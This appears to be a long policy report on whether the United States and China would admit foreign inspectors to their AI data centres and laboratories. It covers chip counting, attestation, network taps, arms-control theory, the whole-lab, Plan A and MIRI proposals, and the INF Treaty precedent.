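# Whether the United States and China would accept the most intrusive AI inspections

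## What the inspections would involve and why states resist them

An arms control inspection is a visit to a facility by foreign or international officials, under rules the host has accepted in advance, to check that the host is keeping an agreement. States have admitted inspectors under nuclear, chemical and conventional weapons treaties, the earliest from the 1950s. Several researchers now propose extending the practice to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building them. The most demanding proposals would place foreign inspectors inside the data centres and laboratories of the United States and China, which are far ahead of all other countries in the field, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Whether the two governments would agree depends largely on what those inspectors would see.

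Frontier models run on specialised processors called chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres, buildings with heavy power supplies and cooling plant. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, analysts convert chips of different power into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak number of operations per second by that of the H100, a processor from the American company Nvidia. During a training run, which often lasts months, the chips process enormous quantities of data and adjust billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, to improve its output. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the run, which developers count in FLOP. After training, similar chips run the model for its users, which is called inference. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users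 Explorer*, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and used roughly half for research and training and half for inference.

### What an inspector would need to find out

The number of chips in the world is the easiest thing to establish, because so few companies can make them. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, and three firms supply the fast memory they need. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite a world total of 20.2 million frontier chips from the research institute Epoch AI. (The unit is probably H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Google's 5 million H100-equivalents at about a quarter of the total.) Of these, 15.7 million have a known corporate owner. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million of the remainder to China and 3.36 million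 to a mixture of smaller firms and unknown owners. These figures are outside estimates, because companies often do not publish exact sales, as The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* notes. A treaty would need firmer figures. Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, propose that the leading chip producers hand over their production and sales records, which can be checked without entering a laboratory.

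Finding the chips is harder. Satellite images can reveal large data centres by their cooling equipment, down to a power draw of about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten base that figure on a single test, in which an image classifier found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The cooling units for 1,000 chips look like those of a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that an owner who is trying to hide could conceal even a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

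States can use satellites and spies, which arms controllers call national technical means, without the host's permission, but they usually need permission to settle a doubtful case. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore pairs satellite images with visits to suspect sites. A challenge inspection is a visit that one party can demand wherever it suspects a breach, whether or not the site has been declared. Chips that their owners have already declared can be checked less intrusively. A trusted server can estimate how far away a chip is by timing its replies, which take longer to arrive from a greater distance. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this method as not invasive and a video walkthrough directed by an auditor as relatively invasive.

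Counting and locating chips does not show what they are running. Nor does a register of owners show who is training what, because most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that one state cannot reliably learn the details of another's computations from outside, and that checking rules about them requires the host's cooperation. Power draw, heat and network traffic give some clues at the perimeter, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would add continuous on-site verification of chip use. Inspectors could also rerun a declared workload and compare the results, or collect attestations, which are cryptographically signed statements by the hardware about what it has run. *Domestic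 frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a much lighter version, in which inspectors would examine only randomly chosen chips or racks to see whether anyone had tampered with remote monitors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers physical inspection feasible today, but very labour-intensive and subject to gaps between visits.

Research leaves less evidence than anything else inspectors would check, and checking it becomes more important over time. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability, so a fixed ceiling on training compute permits increasingly dangerous work. Under the scheme in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), high-risk organisations would declare themselves and let an AI system screen their code, experiment logs and research documents. Human inspectors would see only suspected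 breaches. Some of these organisations would also house full-time auditors, as every American nuclear power plant has housed resident federal inspectors since 1978. Interviews and whistleblowers require no new technology, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) expects them to be critical if a regime has to start soon. Choussat and Khoja's whole-lab inspection is the most intrusive of these proposals, combining physical access to AI companies with read-only access to their messages, worklogs, code and records of chip use.

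The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a nuclear disarmament research centre at Uppsala University in Sweden, compares verification systems by how many inspection mechanisms they have, how deep the access goes, who the inspectors are, and whether visits happen automatically or on request. By those measures, the most intrusive arrangements for AI are resident foreign inspectors who can see what a data centre's chips are running, and standing access to a developer's internal records. Challenge inspections are also among the most intrusive, because the suspect site may be military. Sales records, satellite images and location checks are far less intrusive.

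### Sovereignty, military secrecy and commercial secrecy

Governments object to intrusive access on three separate grounds, and the remedies for them differ.

The sovereignty objection is about who may enter national territory and who may give orders there, so it applies even if inspectors learn nothing. A state that accepts challenge inspections gives up some of its right to refuse entry, and some AI proposals go further. Koopmanschap and Barten outline a control regime that would completely shut down a facility if every other check failed, and they leave open who would operate the regime. They also concede that legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles may limit the regime before technical ones do.

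Inspections could reveal information about a state's military and intelligence services to a rival. According to Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026), a monitor checking that a training run stayed below a threshold might learn how fast the state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks lie, and which facilities support national-security work. Building AI data centres away from sensitive military installations, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends, can reduce this exposure, but only if the armed forces do not then rent space in them.

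Inspections could expose commercial secrets to competitors. A frontier AI laboratory's methods are its most valuable industrial process, and Daley points out that even a series of aggregate reports on chip use may reveal the timing of its experiments. Confidentiality rules and a neutral inspectorate might satisfy a company worried about its competitors, but they would do less to reassure a defence ministry that regards the same methods as a strategic asset.

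### Why arms control is rare

The two secrecy objections are versions of an older problem. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states hardly ever agree to limit arms when doing so would often save them money. The usual explanation is fear of cheating, but Coe and Vaynman argue that a state can remove this fear by opening its territory far enough, which leaves the question of why states decline to do so.

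Their model has two states. B could arm in secret; A would answer with sanctions, counter-arming or war. In each period B can pay a cost k for a chance λ of acquiring the weapon, and monitoring detects an attempt with probability τ. B keeps to a deal only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here S is the surplus that the deal creates by sparing both sides an arms race or a war, W is what B could expect from a conflict once newly armed, V is what B would receive as punishment, and δ discounts the future. The left side is what B stands to lose, weighted by the chance that A finds out, either because the effort succeeds and becomes obvious (λ) or because it has not yet succeeded and monitoring exposes it (τ(1 − λ)). The right side is the expected gain from cheating, minus its cost. The faster B can arm, and the more the weapon matters, the higher τ must be. If satellites and spies alone make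 τ high enough, the two can make a deal without inspectors. Otherwise B has to admit A's inspectors.

Letting A in may also improve A's prospects in a conflict. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. Beyond some level of access, A would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. B expects this and refuses. Because of this transparency-security trade-off, a deal needs a level of access high enough to expose cheating but low enough to keep B safe. When other secrets are close to what inspectors must check, no such level exists. In the model, a deal would always be possible without the trade-off, however strong the temptation to cheat, because B could keep granting more access until cheating became pointless.

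Coe and Vaynman support the theory with cases. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use them to help overthrow it. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses, and the great powers' most successful agreement covered only large warships, which spies could count. The arms races in these cases and in the Cold War make up almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries, though that figure does not show how much of the arming the trade-off caused. An older literature put most of the blame on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman answer that domestic hawks are hard to satisfy because the other side will not accept close enough monitoring. In a later book, Vaynman gives domestic change a larger role, arguing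 that leadership transitions or unrest can lead adversaries to risk agreements with intensive verification.

The trade-off is also more severe for some technologies than for others. Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, describe this variation using two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. Integration is how deeply the technology is embedded in the armed forces and in ordinary industry. When the uses are hard to distinguish, inspectors must look more closely, and when the technology is highly integrated, a closer look exposes more.

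Missile silos are easy to distinguish from civilian facilities and weakly integrated into the civilian economy. Long-range missiles were harder to distinguish in 1964, when Soviet space rockets and military missiles shared boosters and launch sites. Washington therefore demanded on-site inspections to verify a proposed freeze, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s the military missiles stood in hardened silos, American intelligence could tell them from space launchers, and Washington no longer demanded inspections. Biotechnology is closely integrated into the civilian economy, and its military uses are hard to distinguish from its civilian ones. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological agent, in a plant full of valuable processes that have nothing to do with weapons.

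AI data centres are harder to classify. Large ones are visible, but outsiders cannot see how the chips are used, and integration is high because the same cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Daley places them uneasily between silos and biotechnology. Vaynman and Volpe are more pessimistic about military AI in general, which they expect to fall in a "dead zone" where both problems are severe and controls fail. Part of the disagreement comes from what would be limited. A ban on certain military uses would require inspectors to tell a military system from a civilian one, possibly by reading its code. A limit on all training runs above a given size, whoever ordered them, would not require that distinction, and large runs are hard to conceal. Such a limit would make detection easier but would not reduce integration, so foreign inspectors would still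 be inside a building that also holds the host's commercial and military work.

Better monitoring tools may not make the bargain workable. Daley argues that software good enough to detect an undeclared training run can also be used on innocuous data to infer things the host doesn't want known. The host then restricts the data, which raises doubts about its compliance and leads the other side to ask for more access. He considers it unproven that monitoring can show compliance without revealing anything else when the adversary is a state.

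### Who has inspected whom

States have nonetheless accepted inspectors on many occasions, and the Alva Myrdal Centre's database records who they were. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) examines 99 verified compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties between 1959 and 2015. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues) counts the same 99 mechanisms in 31 agreements. In bilateral agreements, 95% of the mechanisms (58 of 61) were party-on-party, meaning the two states inspected each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did at missile factories under the INF Treaty of 1987. In multilateral agreements, 53% of the mechanisms were party-on-party, 26% used bodies that the treaty itself had created, and 21% used existing outside organisations.

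On this record, a deal between Washington and Beijing alone would probably mean American officials in Chinese facilities and Chinese officials in American ones, the arrangement to which secrecy objections are strongest. Chennery and colleagues also found that institutional bodies carried out 9 of the 13 challenge verifications in the data, though they ran only about a fifth of all mechanisms. States seem to prefer a neutral inspector for the most accusatory kind of visit, but 13 cases are few. The sample also includes only arrangements that governments accepted, so it cannot show how often they refused. The full database covers 128 agreements, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), which suggests that most arms control agreements contain no verified mechanism.

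Andersson Sundén and colleagues see limits to the analogy with AI as well. The nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, whereas one cluster of chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons, so inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous rather than whether a substance is present. They would also have to revise their procedures constantly, since AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. Recruitment would be awkward because international nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while the senior engineers whose work they would have to understand may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

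## The AI proposals: inspectors in laboratories and audited data centres

Three recent proposals would put foreign inspectors inside AI facilities in the United States and China. Whole-lab inspection, which Choussat and Khoja proposed in August 2026, would let inspectors into the companies that develop frontier models. Plan A, the scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), relies mainly on visits to data centres and chip factories, and would make most research public. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a November 2025 draft by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would move almost all AI chips into buildings where inspectors have continuous access.

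### Whole-lab inspection

Sceptics of an AI slowdown say that states would accept monitoring only if it protected their secrets, and that no device yet does this reliably against a hostile government. Choussat and Khoja, two researchers at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, reply that the United States and China can do without such devices if they admit inspectors.

The United States and China would each place inspectors inside the other's AI companies. The inspectors could enter the buildings, read the records and question employees about their work. Choussat and Khoja compare this access to a chief information security officer's, except that inspectors could not operate anything. They say much of the monitoring is already in place, because most AI companies record employees' screens and keystrokes to produce training data, and keep logs of every experiment and every job sent to the chips.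 Setting up an inspection would mostly mean giving inspectors permission to read these records.

The main activity to forbid would be autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design better AI systems with little human involvement. Inspectors could check the purpose of the jobs using the most chips, limit how long AI agents work unsupervised, and monitor how much computing power a company uses to run its own models internally. They could also police post-training, which follows the main training run and teaches a model particular skills, such as writing software. They would test the model before and after post-training, and check which skills the training material was meant to improve. Work on safety or medicine could go ahead.

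Inspectors need such deep access to enforce rules like these because a permitted experiment and a banned one may use the same number of chips for the same number of days. Only someone who knows what each experiment is for can tell them apart.

### A day at an inspected laboratory

Suppose a team of Chinese inspectors uses these powers for a day at an American laboratory. Choussat and Khoja give no timetable, so the order of events here is only an illustration. The team wants to know whether any large computing job on the company's chips is forbidden research.

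Inspectors passing through a company's security would learn how it screens visitors, where its cameras are and which floors need a second badge. They would also see who works there.

At nine the inspectors open the record of jobs that ran overnight and sort it by size. This may be their most useful document of the day, since a forbidden training run would need many chips for a long time. It also shows how much computing power the company has and how it divides that power between customers and research. The inspectors can also use the size and timing of the largest jobs to guess when the company's next model will be ready.

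Two of the largest computing jobs have uninformative names, so the inspectors open the code and the experiment logs. To judge whether a job breaks the rules, they have to understand it, and in doing so they learn the model's design, the mixture of training data and the settings that kept the run stable. The logs also record failed experiments, which a rival could then avoid repeating and would not have learned about from a published paper or a finished product.

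The company shows the inspectors what its latest post-training was for and how much the model improved. They see the practice tasks and grading methods, and learn what an unreleased model can do. If that model is good at finding flaws in software, the test results are also of military interest.

In the afternoon they search the company's internal messages for signs of an undeclared project. The messages also contain customers' names, contract terms, legal advice, quarrels between managers and complaints about pay, all of which an intelligence officer looking for someone to recruit would want to read. There are too many messages to read by hand, so Choussat and Khoja suggest that inspectors direct the company's own AI agents, or trusted outside ones, to flag possible violations. Either the inspectors would have to rely on software that their host controls, or the host would have to let a rival's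 software read everything.

The inspectors then interview staff. An engineer explaining why her computing job needed so many chips could also reveal which of her colleagues solved the hard part.

The inspectors' last stop is the data centre, where they count the chips and compare the total with the company's declaration. They also see who made the equipment, how the network is laid out, how much spare power and cooling there is, and where a single failure would stop the whole cluster. If the company rents part of the building to the armed forces, the inspectors see the entrance to that part too.

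By evening the inspectors can probably answer the question they came with. Read-only access has kept them from changing anything, but they will remember what they read. Choussat and Khoja's list of records to open doesn't include the model weights, so the company could withhold its most valuable file. But by lunchtime the inspectors had already seen most of what a well-equipped competitor would need to train a similar model, and they can come back the next day.

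### Plan A

The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of an uncontrolled race. Plan A is another year-by-year story, which its authors call a recommendation rather than a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they do not expect anyone to prevent superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best humans at everything), but think governments could delay it until 2040.

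*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) sets out the inspection terms from the scenario and its supplements. They begin in 2029, after an American president proposes a deal and Beijing accepts. Large data-centre owners and their suppliers publicly declare what they have bought and sold, starting with companies that bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents. Within a year the count extends to anyone with more than 0.001% of the world's AI compute, about 2,800 H100-equivalents. Each side sends inspectors to the other's sites. All new training stops, though companies may keep running existing models, and each side installs devices in the other's data centres to confirm that nobody is training.

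By the end of that year, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI compute. If 2,800 H100-equivalents are 0.001% of the total, then 1% is about 2.8 million, more than OpenAI's entire fleet in 2025. Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed to the scenario, uses a slightly higher figure, 1.5%, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. He reports the team's calculation that a secret project of that size would still need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

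Alexander writes that both countries also move the remaining chips into licensed data centres, which he calls "whitesites", and that each may send auditors to the other's. The auditors confirm that the monitoring equipment is in place and that nobody has tampered with it, while others in the chip factories make sure that new chips go to whitesites too. Inspectors have no reason to visit homes or ordinary offices. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model on everyday devices would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, which no government could arrange in secret.

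Training resumes in 2030 below a ceiling on capability that the two countries raise together. From then on, almost all AI research is public so that rival laboratories and outside auditors can see how each frontier model was trained. Laboratories therefore lose their trade secrets to the whole world instead of to one foreign government. The leading company loses more commercially than it would under whole-lab inspection, although inspectors hold less secret information.

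Plan A is supposed to keep customers' inference private. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, objects that optical taps in the data centres would make nearly all inference physically readable by governments. It adds that the plan guarantees only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide for a consumer service that retains no data. A member of the Plan A team answered that the plan would still work with a much larger private share.

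The host would also lose sole control over whether its chips keep running. Under the plan's "mutually assured compute destruction", each side builds its new data centres where the other could wreck or seize them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* adds that each country's chips would need encrypted "continue" messages from the other to run. A government can shut down a large part of its rival's economy by withholding these messages, whereas an inspector who finds a violation can only report it.

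Plan A does not assume that inspectors would be welcome. Hamamoto recounts alternative branches of the scenario in which access is the problem. In one, other countries ask how they can verify American compliance and get no satisfactory answer, because foreign inspectors in American data centres are out of the question. In another, China insists on checking for itself, Washington refuses to admit Chinese inspectors, and the talks fail. Five of Plan A's authors estimated the chance that something like it will happen, and their answers ranged from 3% to 15%.

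### The MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues want to halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to control it, which they think could take decades. An executive council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern their proposed agreement, and a technical body would coordinate verification. The draft also supports separate efforts by the two countries to check on each other, so neither would have to depend on the technical body's findings.

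The draft prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. Developers had already exceeded the upper limit in 2025. Scher and colleagues put the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. Companies could keep running existing models, so the inspectors' basic task is to tell inference from training. Scher and colleagues expect this to require continuing physical access to the chips at first. Later, tamper-resistant functions built into the chips might allow fewer visits.

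Under the MIRI draft, nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. The limit is probably so low because a group of chips that small is too slow to be much of a threat. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second in a common training format. Sixteen of them, running at half that rate, would take about two weeks to reach the 10²² threshold and about four years to reach the 10²⁴ limit. But 16 H100s cost only about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would also apply to universities, hospitals and small firms that have no plans to build a frontier model. The draft would therefore affect far more owners than whole-lab inspection would, though most of them less deeply than the few companies whose labs were inspected.

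Limits on chips do not stop people from finding better algorithms, so the draft also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or would undermine verification. Inspectors would check compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers. A host country would lose some privacy and the freedom to pursue whole lines of research.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would give up the American lead in AI and risk leaking sensitive information through verification. They consider this worthwhile because the alternative may be human extinction. A government that thinks extinction is much less likely does not have this reason to accept the risk of leaks. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that the political will for an agreement does not yet exist.

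### Whether the secrets leak anyway

Choussat and Khoja accept that inspectors would see a great deal, but argue that a determined state can already get most of it without inspections. Employees move between companies, publish their research and describe breakthroughs on internal message boards. Foreign agents can bribe or coerce insiders, and hackers can get in through networking software or equipment altered before delivery.

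There is some evidence for this. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examines the security of American data centres and AI developers, and lists concerns about hardware and software supply chains, personnel, and the physical signals that equipment gives off. According to Rodriguez, an interviewer for the *80,000 Hours* podcast, security experts at major laboratories told Daniel Kokotajlo, the head of the AI Futures Project, that they were "probably penetrated by the CCP already" (the Chinese Communist Party). This testimony is second-hand, comes from unnamed people, and is a working assumption about what China could take, so it does not establish that China has taken anything.

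The best-known form of copying, distillation, does not require a break-in. A developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, says Chinese models are close to American ones because of Chinese talent, loopholes in export controls and large-scale distillation. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and argues for tighter controls, so its account is not neutral. Distillation is a limited substitute for inspection, because the copier gets an imitation of the model's behaviour but learns nothing directly about the original training code, the failed experiments or the layout of the data centre.

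Any leaks of American methods to China have not closed the gap in AI. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company would need about six months to catch up if the United States paused alone, and *Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead at perhaps eight months. Part of that lead comes from better access to chips, so its size is a poor measure of secrecy. Still, if China were getting American methods promptly and in full, the gap should depend on hardware alone, and nobody has shown that it does.

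Choussat and Khoja want inspectors because foreign intelligence services cannot read a laboratory's records reliably enough to know whether it is obeying a slowdown. Spies get fragments and cannot tell what is missing, while inspectors would get the whole record, with employees on hand to explain it. But this creates a tension in their argument, because the complete record that makes an inspection good evidence of compliance would be just as useful to a competing laboratory.

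Lawful access is also harder to end. A company that discovers a spy can dismiss him, fix the security gap and ask for a prosecution, but it would have to keep admitting a treaty inspector who had learned the same things, because shutting him out would violate the treaty. Inspections could also make other hostile acts easier. Choussat and Khoja suggest that if one side refused inspection or later revoked it, the other could still slow it down with cyberattacks on its training runs or sabotage of its suppliers. Inspectors who had toured the data centres would know what to target, which is the danger that Coe and Vaynman identified in military inspections.

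Choussat and Khoja could fairly reply that stolen methods are worth less during a slowdown, since the thief's own laboratories are under inspection and cannot openly use them in a forbidden run. That protects the host only while the agreement lasts, and a cautious government would consider what its rival would know if it collapsed. The evidence of leaks is also almost entirely about American companies, and the argument would persuade Beijing only if it held for Chinese ones.

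### Ways to reveal less

The obvious way to limit what inspections expose is to give inspectors an answer without giving them the records. It would help if the host could check what a monitor has collected, a property Daley calls filterability. A company could then confirm that a report about chip use did not also contain a customer's documents. But inspectors worry that a host allowed to look through the evidence will remove whatever is incriminating. A good design has to let the host keep the data private without letting the host change it.

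Attestation is the most mature of these tools. Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, explains that outsiders can already verify that processors and network chips are, for example, genuine Nvidia products with the latest security updates. A related technology, confidential computing, creates a protected area inside the processor and lets an outsider verify which program is running there. An inspector could in principle confirm that a chip was running an approved program without seeing the data it was processing. However, each attestation covers only the chip that produces it, so even a complete set would not reveal undeclared chips in another room. Aarne proposes linking attestations to tamper-evident cameras and logs of who entered the building, though the complete system was still a proposal in 2025.

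Network monitoring works from outside the chip. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose placing a tap on every wire that carries information between a cluster and the outside world. The tap calculates a hash of the traffic, a short string of characters that changes if any part of the data changes. Nobody can reconstruct the data from the hash. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes a similar system in which the inspector receives only signed hashes and the host stores the readable data. Later the inspector picks some records and asks for the data behind them. If the host has altered that data, it will no longer match the hashes.

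The inspector can request a random sample of the data centre's records instead of all of them. If a fraction *f* of the records is false and the inspector draws *n*, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With 1% of the records false, 300 draws give a chance of about 95%, whether the data centre produced a million records or a billion.

Matching fingerprints show that the host has not changed the data since the tap recorded it, but not that the declared work produced the data. Testing that requires running the sampled work again and comparing the results, on a computer that will contain the host's secrets. A sealed cluster, a group of machines with no network connection, is meant for this task. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, proposes combining sealed machines and physical guards with memory wiping, and repeating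 each calculation on several different trusted computers. The repetition would make a single compromised machine less likely to falsify the result.

These tools are at very different stages. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing security cameras immediately if the host let them in, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Attestation and confidential computing already exist in products. Taps at the edge of a data centre are close to practical. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya considers them likely to be viable and estimates their upfront cost at less than 0.01% of the data centre's, or under $100,000 for a $1 billion site. He expects that monitoring the far heavier traffic between the chips inside would have to be introduced gradually. Memory wiping is at the stage of a first test.

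Nobody seems to have combined the pieces at full scale. The American think tank IFP recommends that a government-led consortium prototype the technology, set up test facilities and coordinate the construction of one fully verifiable data centre. Harack and colleagues think that governments could verify compliance with rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, including building special hardware. Astral Codex Ten estimates that Plan A's monitoring technology would take one to two years. The AI Futures Project's own assessment is less encouraging. Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that it lists core work on physical inspection, large-scale monitoring and preventing leaks from the equipment as not started or not on track.

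### Who would trust the devices

The inspecting state may suspect that a monitoring device supplied by the host was designed to give false readings. If the inspecting state supplies the device instead, the host may suspect that it collects more information than it should, or that it could damage the data centre on command. Once installed, the device sits for months in a building that the host controls, so the inspecting state also has to consider whether it has been altered or replaced.

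This problem is particularly awkward for attestation, because the inspector has to trust the company that made the chip and holds the keys that sign its statements. A Chinese inspector checking the attestation of an Nvidia chip in Texas would be relying on an American company, subject to American law, for evidence against another American company. An American inspector would have the same difficulty with a Huawei chip in China. Beijing has already objected to the possibility of tracking functions in the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies buy.

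Network taps are partly meant to avoid the need for a processor that both governments trust. A device that only calculates hashes can be simple, which makes it easier for both sides to take apart and examine. It also poses less risk to the host because hashes reveal so little. According to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, the scheme can still match each piece of work to the hardware that performed it and the time it ran, and so check whether chips were training models or serving customers.

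Some trust is still necessary. In all of these designs, people have to walk through the data centre to confirm that every wire has a tap, that no chips sit outside the monitored area, and that nobody has opened the devices since the last visit. Better tools could spare the host the most intrusive part of the inspection, when visitors read code and private messages, but foreign officials would still be on the premises. The tools also help least with rules about research, because tapping a data centre's wires doesn't reveal what scientists intend to do next.

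### Why either side would stay

Friedman's objection to Plan A would hold even if every device worked. He argues that monitoring can show whether a government has broken an obligation, but cannot give it a reason to keep accepting the obligation as technology, leaders and relative power change. He points out that the project's own analysis gives the agreement roughly a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. He also disputes the word "trustless", which supporters use for a deal that holds up even if each side expects the other to cheat. Each government would still have to trust the first declarations of compute, the rules for classifying what inspectors find, the body that settles disputes, and the other side not to use its inspectors as spies.

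In Coe and Vaynman's inequality, better monitoring raises the probability that a cheat loses *S*, the surplus from the deal, but does not increase *S*. Friedman doubts that *S* is large enough for both sides under Plan A. He argues that the concessions that might attract China, access to research and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is least likely to make. The agreement may also be hard to sustain, since Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, finds that growing compute makes a monitored pause harder to maintain the longer it lasts.

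*Is it Actually a Deal?* makes a related criticism of the plan's politics. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress on models that keep learning after release. Everyone can see this because research is open. American regulators want a ban, Chinese regulators see no danger, and the two presidents bargain and threaten each other until Beijing gives way. The monitoring works perfectly, but it leads to a confrontation. The essay argues that governments would hesitate to make their economies so vulnerable to each other without agreed procedures for settling such disputes.

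The threat of destroying each other's data centres is meant to keep both sides in the agreement. Friedman thinks it could instead tempt each government to strike first in a crisis, because the data centres are exposed and valuable targets. In the discussion below *Is it Actually a Deal?*, its author adds that nuclear deterrence depends on radar that can detect a launch, whereas warning of a dangerous advance in AI would come from experts who often disagree.

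A member of the Plan A team replied that even a loosely structured agreement would be a significant improvement on the present race, and that whichever country is falling behind will have more reason to want one. That may explain why a government would sign, but it is a weaker reason to stay, because a country that has caught up no longer has the same motive. Friedman would start with much less: managed access to declared civilian clusters (the host may restrict what inspectors see), limited inspections, concessions that either side can reverse, and fixed withdrawal periods.

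## The INF Treaty: American and Soviet inspectors at missile factories

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is the closest precedent for American and Chinese inspectors working in each other's AI facilities. US President Ronald Reagan and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed it on 8 December 1987. Both countries agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, about 2,700 in total, and each stationed inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants.

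### Why Moscow stopped refusing

The United States had been proposing on-site inspection to the Soviet Union for more than 30 years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A New Treaty, A New Agency*, but few agreements before the late 1980s included it. One exception was the Stockholm Document of September 1986, in which 35 states agreed to let small teams of foreign officers inspect large military exercises. The host could not refuse a team, but quotas on inspections were so tight that only five took place in 1987.

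The INF talks were mainly about the Soviet SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads and a range of 5,000 kilometres, and the Pershing II and cruise missiles that the United States began deploying in Western Europe in 1983. Soviet negotiators walked out that November and did not return until March 1985, the month Gorbachev came to power. Two Foreign Ministry officials, Kokeyev and Androsov, recount in *Verification* how Soviet policy on verification then changed dramatically.

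At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev agreed in principle to intrusive on-site verification, according to the official narrative that accompanies the *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987). But he would sign only if the United States confined its missile-defence research to laboratories. He dropped that condition on 28 February 1987.

Gorbachev's reasons were largely political, judging by the Soviet records in the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019). His adviser Alexander Yakovlev wrote that a scandal over secret arms sales to Iran had weakened Reagan, and that only a major Soviet initiative could produce an agreement before Reagan left office. Yakovlev thought the necessary concessions would not harm Soviet security. Gorbachev made much the same case to the Politburo the next day. The Soviet military supported the treaty because the American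 missiles in Europe could reach Soviet targets very quickly. None of these reasons depended on better monitoring technology, and they fit Vaynman's argument about changes of leadership.

### The American reversal

On 12 March 1987, American negotiators in Geneva presented what was probably the most sweeping inspection plan in the history of arms control. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts*, either side could send inspectors at short notice to any site it suspected, and the host could not refuse. Each side would also keep about 200 people at six to 14 of the other's missile facilities. One official conceded that the Soviets could in principle demand to visit CIA headquarters, but he expected them not to, because the Americans would then demand to visit the KGB. Few American officials believed the Kremlin would accept the whole package.

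In April, Gorbachev offered Secretary of State George Shultz a verification regime that went beyond the American one, according to the National Security Archive. Soviet negotiators in Geneva offered less. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Overview of the INF Negotiations* (1988), an official history, records that the Soviet draft treaty of 27 April left out inspections of suspect sites. Soviet negotiators could not explain key parts of their plan, even as Moscow claimed publicly that it was more demanding than the American one. The plan was more demanding in some respects, since it would have given Soviet inspectors access to private factories working for the American government and to American military bases in countries that had never held the missiles.

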